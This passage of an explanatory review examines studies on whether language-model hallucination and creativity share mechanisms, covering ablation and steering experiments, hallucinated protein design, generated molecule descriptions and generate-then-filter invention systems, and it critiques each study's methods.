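To find the best layer, the researchers gave equal weight to accuracy and creativity (rescaled to run from 0 to 1). The best was layer 8 in Llama 2-7B and layer 4 in Llama 2-13B, both well before the end. In Llama 3-8B it was layer 30 of 32, but the researchers recommend an earlier one to save computing time. The results show that the final layer is not always the best source of varied correct answers. Stopping early removes all the later layers at once, so the experiment does not show that a layer which produces varied answers also causes false ones.

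### Disabling parts of two models

Glazer and colleagues removed much smaller parts of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to test whether the parts that support creative writing also cause factual errors.

Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each token separately. Every head and block adds a list of numbers to a running total, called the residual stream, and the model calculates its next-token probabilities from the final total. Ablation means removing one of these contributions to see what changes.

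Glazer and colleagues ablated each component by replacing its contribution with that contribution's average over many texts, because replacing it with zeros can disrupt the rest of the network. The component then adds the same numbers whatever the text is about. They ablated attention heads one at a time. Ablating a whole MLP block damaged the text too much, so they divided each block into quarters.

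The study ranked the components by how much creativity fell without them on two story benchmarks. On the first, CS4, GPT-4 judged creativity. On the second, models write a story of up to five sentences that contains three given words, and the story is scored for surprise, measured as the average change in meaning from one sentence to the next. The ten components with the best combined rank in each model became its "creativity-critical" set.

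Glazer and colleagues then ablated each of these components while the models answered 2,000 questions from each of two factual tests, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Several of the ablations raised accuracy more than almost any of 200 random ablations did. They barely changed how well the models predicted ordinary text, and answers stayed about the same length, so neither general damage nor shorter answers explains the gains.

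Many of the corrected errors are confusions between closely related things. Qwen originally answered that Italy hosted the 2006 football World Cup, which Germany hosted and Italy won. It also said that Ralph Fiennes played Oskar Schindler in *Schindler's List*, when he played Amon Göth. These mistakes are not creative, but the same component might still help a model move from one idea to a related one in a story.

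Other corrections have more to do with following the question. When asked which decade of the seventeenth century saw the creation of the New Model Army, Qwen first answered "1645", which is the right year, and after ablation "1640s". When asked what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of, it changed "clothing", which is true but not specific enough, to "skirt". Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from answers that match the question more precisely, not from fewer hallucinations.

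Glazer and colleagues report factual gains only for the components that clearly beat the random ones. They print examples for nine of the twenty components, four of ten in Llama and five of ten in Qwen. Luck is unlikely to explain so many, because if each component had a 5% chance of passing by accident, four or more out of ten would pass only about once in a thousand tries. But because of this selection, the result applies only to some of the components that matter for creativity, perhaps fewer than half.

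A fairer random comparison would also match each component with others of the same type from nearby layers. All nine components printed in the paper lie in layers 10 to 17, and five of them are MLP quarters. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and 128 MLP quarters, so a uniform random draw from all candidates would consist mostly of heads, many of them in other layers. A single head probably has less influence than an MLP quarter.

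### Steering towards and away from creativity

Ablation removes something from a model, whereas steering adds something. To find a direction for creativity, Glazer and colleagues had each model write pairs of stories from 50 sets of three words. For "petrol, diesel, pump", one prompt asked for an unusual story that was not about filling a vehicle at a petrol station, and the other asked for a straightforward story. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories of each kind and subtracted one average from the other:

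$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{creative}} - \bar{h}_{\text{standard}}$$

The result, $v$, is the steering vector. As the model writes, a program replaces its activity $h$ in one layer with $h + \alpha v$ at every token. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the unusual stories, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away from them. The accuracy figures below are for TriviaQA.

| Strength ($\alpha$) | Llama accuracy | Llama surprise | Qwen accuracy | Qwen surprise |
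|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Steering away from creativity gives the clearer trade-off. At −2, surprise falls by about a quarter in both models, while accuracy rises by 4 or 5 percentage points. Steering toward creativity lowers accuracy by 6 points in Llama and 11 in Qwen but raises surprise very little. At +1.5, surprise is slightly lower in both models than with no steering. Glazer and colleagues plot each measure from its own lowest value to its highest, so the small gains in surprise look as large as the losses in accuracy.

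Surprise is also a limited measure of creativity. A story that jumps between unrelated subjects would score well even if it made no sense. Glazer and colleagues cite evidence that the score agrees well with experts' judgements of creativity, but that evidence comes from ordinary stories, and steering might raise the score in ways that experts would not consider creative.

Results on other tests partly address this concern. Steering towards creativity raised Llama's score on the Alternative Uses Test from 19.29 to 28.57, but Qwen's rose only slightly. On the Divergent Association Task, Qwen's score rose from 68.10 to 73.67, while Llama's hardly changed. The vector therefore affects more than the flow of a story, although these tests also mainly measure divergent thinking.

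### What the two directions might share

To find a direction for hallucination, Glazer and colleagues asked each model 500 trivia questions and subtracted its average activity during correct answers from its average during wrong ones. They then compared this vector with the one for creativity by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

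The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, or angles of about 42 and 46 degrees. The latent spaces of these models have several thousand dimensions, where two random directions almost always have a cosine close to 0, so the alignment is not a coincidence.

But vectors taken from a model's activity are not random, so 0 may be the wrong baseline. As a control, Glazer and colleagues made a vector for positive versus negative sentiment from film reviews. In Llama, its cosine with the creativity vector was −0.07. In Qwen, it was −0.46, and the cosine between sentiment and hallucination was −0.39. Glazer and colleagues describe the control as "near zero or negative" and take it as a sign that the alignment is specific to creativity and hallucination. But a cosine of −0.46 is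 substantial, and it would be implausible to infer from it that creativity and negative sentiment share a mechanism.

Sentiment does not explain the alignment itself. Removing the part of each vector that lies along the sentiment direction lowers Qwen's cosine similarity only from 0.74 to about 0.69. But seemingly unrelated vectors can overlap a good deal in this model, so a fair baseline would need many control vectors instead of one.

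Both vectors might simply point from familiar, predictable text towards unfamiliar text, rather than representing creativity or falsehood specifically. The creative prompt rules out the obvious story, so the model has to choose less expected words. Wrong answers tend to come from questions about obscure subjects, where the model is less certain.

Another candidate is the character the model adopts. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three larger models as they played up to 275 roles. The main difference between roles ran from analysts, reviewers and consultants at one end to bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The models' normal assistant character was close to the analysts, and strong steering away from it often produced a mystical or theatrical style. A request for an unusual story might move a model towards the bard end,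 where it may answer trivia questions less accurately. This is a guess, because Lu and colleagues did not measure accuracy on trivia or compare their axis with vectors for creativity or hallucination.

The connection would still be real under either explanation. Random damage could explain why accuracy falls when $\alpha$ is positive, but not why it rises when $\alpha$ is negative or when someone ablates the right component. It remains unclear whether creativity has any special part in it. Researchers could make vectors for other unusual styles, such as pirate slang or legal jargon, and test whether those lower accuracy as much. They could also build the hallucination vector from right and wrong answers to the same questions, so that obscure subjects did not all end up on one side.

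The two models are small, date from 2024 and have similar designs. Glazer and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently, and that their factual tests cover only short answers. Steering is also less dependable than early work suggested, according to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026). It is too early to call the trade-off a structural property of language models in general, as Glazer and colleagues do.

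Even if the trade-off is structural, a model would not have to use one setting for everything. Steering happens while the model is writing, so a system could steer away from creativity for a trivia question and not steer at all for a story. Glazer and colleagues similarly suggest that future models handle factual and creative requests by separate routes.

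## Systems that generate first and check afterwards

A simpler way to separate invention from accuracy is to have a generator propose ideas and a filter test them, as in the divergent and convergent phases that Jiang and colleagues describe. A good final result from such a system could be due to the generator, the filter or both, so it is not enough to prove that hallucination is useful, although some papers present it as proof. To find out which part is responsible, researchers would have to change one and keep the other fixed.

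### Proteins from random sequences

The most successful example is protein design, which Yang and colleagues cite as a precedent for useful hallucination. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues, 2021) used trRosetta, a neural network that predicts the shape from the chain by estimating the distances and angles between every pair of amino acids. These estimates are usually sharp for a natural protein but blurred for a random chain, which almost certainly would not fold into any definite shape.

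To design a protein, a program starts with a random chain of 100 amino acids, replaces one of them at random, and runs the network on the result. It keeps the change if this score rises:

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f\,\|\,f_{\text{natural}})$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. $P$ is the network's prediction for the chain, and $Q$ is the prediction of a similar network that does not receive the sequence, so the first term rewards sharp, specific predictions. The second term penalizes a mixture of amino acids unlike that of known proteins. If a change lowers the score, the program keeps it with probability $e^{\Delta F/T}$, where $\Delta F$ is the change in score and $T$ is a temperature that starts at 0.1 and halves every 5,000 steps. At first, the program has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 0.05.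 After 25,000 steps, the chance is about one in nine million. The program tries 40,000 changes in total.

Anishchenko and colleagues designed 2,000 proteins this way. They picked 297 with high scores from the 30 largest groups of similar shapes, checked these by eye for faults such as internal holes, and chose 129 to produce in bacteria. Of these, 27 formed single molecules or small clusters in solution, and their optical spectra matched the designs. Twenty-one were stable above 70 °C. The researchers determined the detailed structures of three, one of them after altering its surface, and all three broadly matched the predictions. The sequences were unrelated to those of natural proteins.

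This is real novelty, but "hallucination" has another meaning here. The word comes from DeepDream, a Google program that alters a picture until an image-recognition network detects, say, a face more strongly. People called the results hallucinations because they showed no actual face. trRosetta is not a language model, and the method produces designs rather than statements of fact. One of the lead researchers said, in the Institute for Protein Design's *Deep learning dreams up new protein structures* (2021), "At no point did we guide the software toward a particular outcome". That is true of the shape, but the program was optimizing for an explicit target throughout. *De novo design of luciferases using deep learning* later narrowed the target, starting the search from 2,000 natural proteins of one family and also rewarding the geometry of that family's fold.

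A sharp prediction that turns out to be wrong would be the closest equivalent to an ordinary hallucination. The 102 designs that failed in the laboratory contributed nothing to the result. Some of them may be examples of such predictions, although a protein can also fail because it clumps together.

The variety came from the random starting chains, which led to different proteins. Nearly everything else came from selection, which happened up to 40,000 times per protein before any laboratory work. Fewer attempts fail with better generators of this kind. In *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets*, about 74% of roughly 28,000 designs passed computational checks for folding, compared with 0.39% for an older method on a simpler problem.

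### Made-up descriptions with no filter

Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Hallucinations Help?*, tested more directly whether hallucinated text is useful, by passing it on unfiltered. They asked language models yes-or-no questions about molecules, such as whether a molecule inhibits HIV or can cross from the blood into the brain. Each prompt gave the molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes ethanol as "CCO". Some prompts also included a description that a language model had written after being told it was an expert in drug discovery.

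Yuan and colleagues count information as hallucination if the molecule's structure or known properties do not support it. To show that the descriptions were mostly hallucinated, they used a program to compare them with descriptions from MolT5, a model trained on pairs of molecules and texts. Average consistency was between 7% and 21%. But low consistency doesn't show how much of the text was false, because MolT5 can also be wrong. Four of the seven models made worse predictions with MolT5's descriptions than with none.

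As a factual comparison, the researchers used text compiled from PubChem, a chemical database, which gave details such as the molecule's formula, weight and alternative names. They scored predictions by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" molecule above a random "no" molecule. Guessing scores 50%. The averages over five datasets were:

| Model making the predictions | Molecule only | With PubChem text | With the best source of generated text |
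|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.2 | 60.7 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 64.1 | 60.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.6 | 62.3 | 59.4 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.1 | 45.5 | 53.7 |
| ChemLLM-7B | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 65.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 56.1 | 55.3 |

Six of the seven models did better with the PubChem text than with any generated text, even though the last column shows only the best of seven sources for each model. Of the generated descriptions, GPT-4o's helped most overall, raising scores by an average of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for the PubChem text.

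Yuan and colleagues emphasise two gains. Llama-3.1 rose by 15.8 points with descriptions from Llama-3, and Falcon3-Mamba did better with GPT-4o's descriptions than with the facts. Both models started below 50%, so they tended to rank molecules the wrong way round. Reversing Llama-3.1's original rankings would have given 58.3%, slightly more than the 57.5% it reached with Llama-3's descriptions. Reversing Falcon3-Mamba's would have given 55.9%, more than it achieved with any description. The added text may therefore have helped by correcting this tendency, which has little to do with imagination.

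Some of the test sets are also very small. The one on failed clinical trials has 148 molecules, of which 11 failed because of toxicity. Moving one of those 11 from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes the score by 9 points.

To find out which hallucinations helped, the researchers collected 18,872 cases in which a description made Falcon answer correctly with more confidence than under any of the comparison prompts. They report that 85% of these were "structural misdescriptions", meaning errors about atoms, bonds or parts of the molecule, but not how common such errors were in descriptions that didn't help. The labels were assigned by a model and applied to whole descriptions, which could also contain correct statements.

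Across the five datasets, Llama-3's descriptions counted as helpful more often where the right answer was more often "No". In the HIV data, the right answer is "No" for 96% of molecules, and 84% of the descriptions counted as helpful. In the data on crossing into the brain, the figures are 16% and 18%. The other three datasets fall between these two, in the same order on both measures. The simplest explanation is that extra text made Falcon more confident in answering "No", whatever the text said about the molecule. This would not explain the gains in ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks the molecules, but it makes the 18,872 cases poor evidence that false chemistry helps.

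Other experiments show that irrelevant text can change a model's performance. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for instructions that raised scores despite being unrelated to the task. With the best prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73% across seven benchmarks, compared with 60% when told to think step by step. They found these prompts by testing many candidates, so the result doesn't mean that any irrelevant text will help. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, inserted long strings of meaningless characters, such as slashes, before mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 41.8% to 42.1% on one test and from 7.9% to 9.9% on another. Both gains are far smaller than the one in the molecule study.

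The descriptions could also have helped because parts of them were correct. GPT-4o may recognise a molecule and mention its drug class while making several errors about its structure. In *How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage* (2025), hiding the molecule from language models barely affected their answers to questions about it, whereas hiding the drug's name made the answers much worse. Names may also explain part of PubChem's advantage, since its text includes them. *RAG-Enhanced Collaborative LLM Agents for Drug Discovery* (2025) used generated descriptions to train a separate classifier. Descriptions from ordinary models sometimes made its predictions worse than using the molecule's notation alone, while descriptions based on retrieved information improved them on all four datasets.

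A better experiment would give each molecule a description written for a different one. If scores rose just as much, the content of the description would not matter. Researchers could also correct only the false statements in each description and see whether the benefit disappeared. Without such tests, the study shows that generated text sometimes helps weak predictors, but it doesn't show that the false statements cause the improvement.

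### Better checks on the same kind of idea

Galitsky varied the checking. His dataset, Hall2Invent, contains 30 questions about chemical engineering, systems architecture and invention, each designed to make a language model give a plausible but wrong explanation of how something works. He measured how often an answer containing a hallucination led to a feasible invention that was not trivial:

| System | Share leading to an invention |
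|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.06 |
| With constraint checking | 0.16 |
| With abduction | 0.30 |
| With abduction, rival explanations and constraints | 0.39 |

Constraint checking often removed a bad explanation without replacing it, while abduction could offer a replacement. The full system also generated rival explanations, which Galitsky credits with preventing it from settling too early on an obvious design. Evaluators rated the full system's inventions 4.0 out of 5 for novelty on average, compared with 3.4 for abduction alone.

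Without further processing, the hallucinations almost never led to inventions, so the processing deserves most of the credit. (Galitsky writes that the full system "nearly quadruples" the yield of constraint checking, but the full system's 0.39 is about 2.4 times constraint checking's 0.16.) The processing does more than filter, since it also proposes new designs, and it depends on people writing down the relevant engineering knowledge and constraints beforehand.

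The experiment cannot show whether the hallucinations contributed anything, because Galitsky did not run the full system on correct answers to the same questions or on the questions alone. As with his reactor example, the system might have produced the same designs without the false explanations. Thirty questions are also too few for a precise estimate, as he acknowledges.

Rodríguez Álvarez (2026), in *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, built a more elaborate system and then removed its parts one at a time. A generator, Mistral Large, is given "lateral lenses", or perspectives from other fields, and proposes hypotheses. A critic, Gemini 3.1 Pro, criticizes them using web search, and a smaller model condenses the criticism into constraints for the next attempt. After eight rounds, Gemini evaluates the surviving hypotheses.

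The experiment used two problems, how to desalinate seawater and how to break a deadlock in parliament. The first had two random seeds and the second had one, giving three test blocks. Each of six conditions ran ten times per block, for 180 runs. The scores below run from 0 to 1. A hypothesis is structurally valid if it is specific, feasible, logically possible and not a duplicate. The overall index multiplies structural validity, the share of feasible hypotheses, originality, and the rarity of the combination of fields.

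| Condition | Structural validity | Originality | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.411 | 0.389 | 0.053 |
| Model revises its own answer | 0.656 | 0.622 | 0.321 |
| Full system | 0.444 | 0.652 | 0.232 |
| Full system without lateral lenses | 0.561 | 0.647 | 0.243 |
| Full system without condensed criticism | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.222 |
| Full system without web search | 0.411 | 0.651 | 0.187 |

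Simple self-revision did best on the overall index, and direct prompting did worst. Originality also rose with revision, so revision must have changed the ideas as well as sorting them. Without the lateral lenses, every hypothesis counted as feasible, but the combinations of fields were less unusual. The generator and the critic therefore had opposing effects, as Rodríguez Álvarez intended.

The desalination runs show how criticism can improve a proposal. A direct prompt produced a scheme to pump seawater with electric and magnetic fields, which would move the water without removing the salt. In the full system, the critic rejected ideas based on such fields because they would waste heat or break down electrically. The surviving proposal was to use cyclopentane to freeze the water into crystals that exclude the salt and float to the surface. This is much more sensible, but chemists had already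 studied cyclopentane for desalination. The originality score did not reflect this earlier work because it compares a hypothesis's wording with the output of the simpler conditions, not with the scientific literature.

The other measurements are also rough. Gemini served as both critic and evaluator, and no expert checked the hypotheses. The full system called the models many more times than direct prompting did, so the extra computation could explain some of its advantage. Rodríguez Álvarez, who did the work in his first year of upper secondary school, states these limits clearly.

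His conclusion is also more cautious than his title. He writes that the work "does not show that hallucinating is beneficial in itself", only that a system which separates speculation from control can turn some speculative outputs into better hypotheses. Even the role of speculation was not tested directly, since no condition made the generator hallucinate more or less. It ran at a temperature of 1, which leaves a model's usual probabilities unchanged. He compared ways of guiding and checking a generator, not the value of what it made up.

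### Variety without false statements

Xu and colleagues applied Campbell's theory of blind variation and selective retention to AI scientists, systems that propose and test research methods. They changed the generator and the filter separately, and tested the results by running code. The 12 tasks included detecting anomalies in data, designing spacecraft trajectories and predicting brain activity.

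"Blind" here means that the models received little information about the task while generating ideas. They could still search the scientific literature, and each had to cite a paper that supported its proposal. They were not instructed to say anything false. A second stage then received the full task description and turned each idea into a program.

The researchers scored proposals with Simonton's formula for creativity. Across five models, the most creative 1% of proposals averaged 0.530 when the first stage received limited information and 0.462 when the same prompt included everything. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so this difference is less certain than the rise in average non-obviousness from 0.609 to 0.713. Researchers who did not know which method had produced each proposal also rated the limited-information proposals less obvious than those from a method that asks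 for analogies, with averages of 3.64 and 2.97 out of 5.

Xu and colleagues built the filter by training a model on 40,733 earlier proposals and their test results to rank the best 5% above the rest. They tried it on 5,783 other proposals. When it discarded half of them, it kept 79% of those in the top 5% for creativity and 82% of those in the top 5% for usefulness. Random discarding would keep about half of each group. Ordinary language models used as judges did worse, even when given the results of similar proposals.

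Xu and colleagues then added the generator and the filter separately to an existing AI scientist on two tasks. Each improved the final result, and the two together did best. In the task of finding genes whose activity varies across a tissue, withholding information in the generator mainly raised the final score, while the filter mainly reduced the number of tests needed to reach it.

One of the resulting programs detects anomalies by combining two measures that often disagree. Its method comes from a theory of superconductors in which mismatched particles still form pairs. It scored 0.679, compared with 0.629 for the system without the additions and 0.491 for the best existing method. The analogy is as unexpected as many hallucinations, but the physics is real, and the program works whether or not anomalies resemble superconductors.

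This experiment weakens the case that falsehood is a special source of variety, because withholding information also produces variety. But it doesn't compare the two directly. Models given less information about a task may also make more false assumptions about it, and Xu and colleagues did not count these.

### Fiction and art

These systems all check their output because someone needs the protein to fold or the program to run. In *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)*, Pilcher and Tütüncü (2025) removed that requirement. They trained a small Llama model, with about a billion parameters, on 5,000 examples of surreal and metaphorical writing. One example asks what a supernova tastes like, and its answer begins, "A supernova tastes like the edge of eternity". In the mixed-reality version, a user wearing a headset talks to the model, and other programs turn its replies into speech and three-dimensional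 objects that seem to float in the room.

Ten early users tried PIP. Pilcher and Tütüncü report that users found the experience "unsettling in a generative way" and that surreal suggestions led them to reconsider or extend their ideas. The study did not measure creativity or compare PIP with an ordinary model asked to write something strange, so these comments are encouraging but provide little evidence of how much the special training helped.

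It is also not clear that the system hallucinates. The user has asked for an invention, and a supernova has no known taste for the model to get wrong. In Tang and colleagues' terms, most of this is licensed novelty. The training examples also teach a style of writing rather than a habit of making factual errors. Someone using the system to write a story still filters its output by choosing which images to keep.

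Users may mistake an invention for a fact, so Pilcher and Tütüncü recommend clear labels, user consent, and separate imaginative and factual modes. Cheung (2026), in *Dreaming Is Not a Bug*, proposes a stricter separation for AI companions. A model would produce deliberately strange "dreams" only while it was not talking to anyone, and these would never appear directly in its conversations. Unmarked hallucinations in a live conversation would still count as faults.
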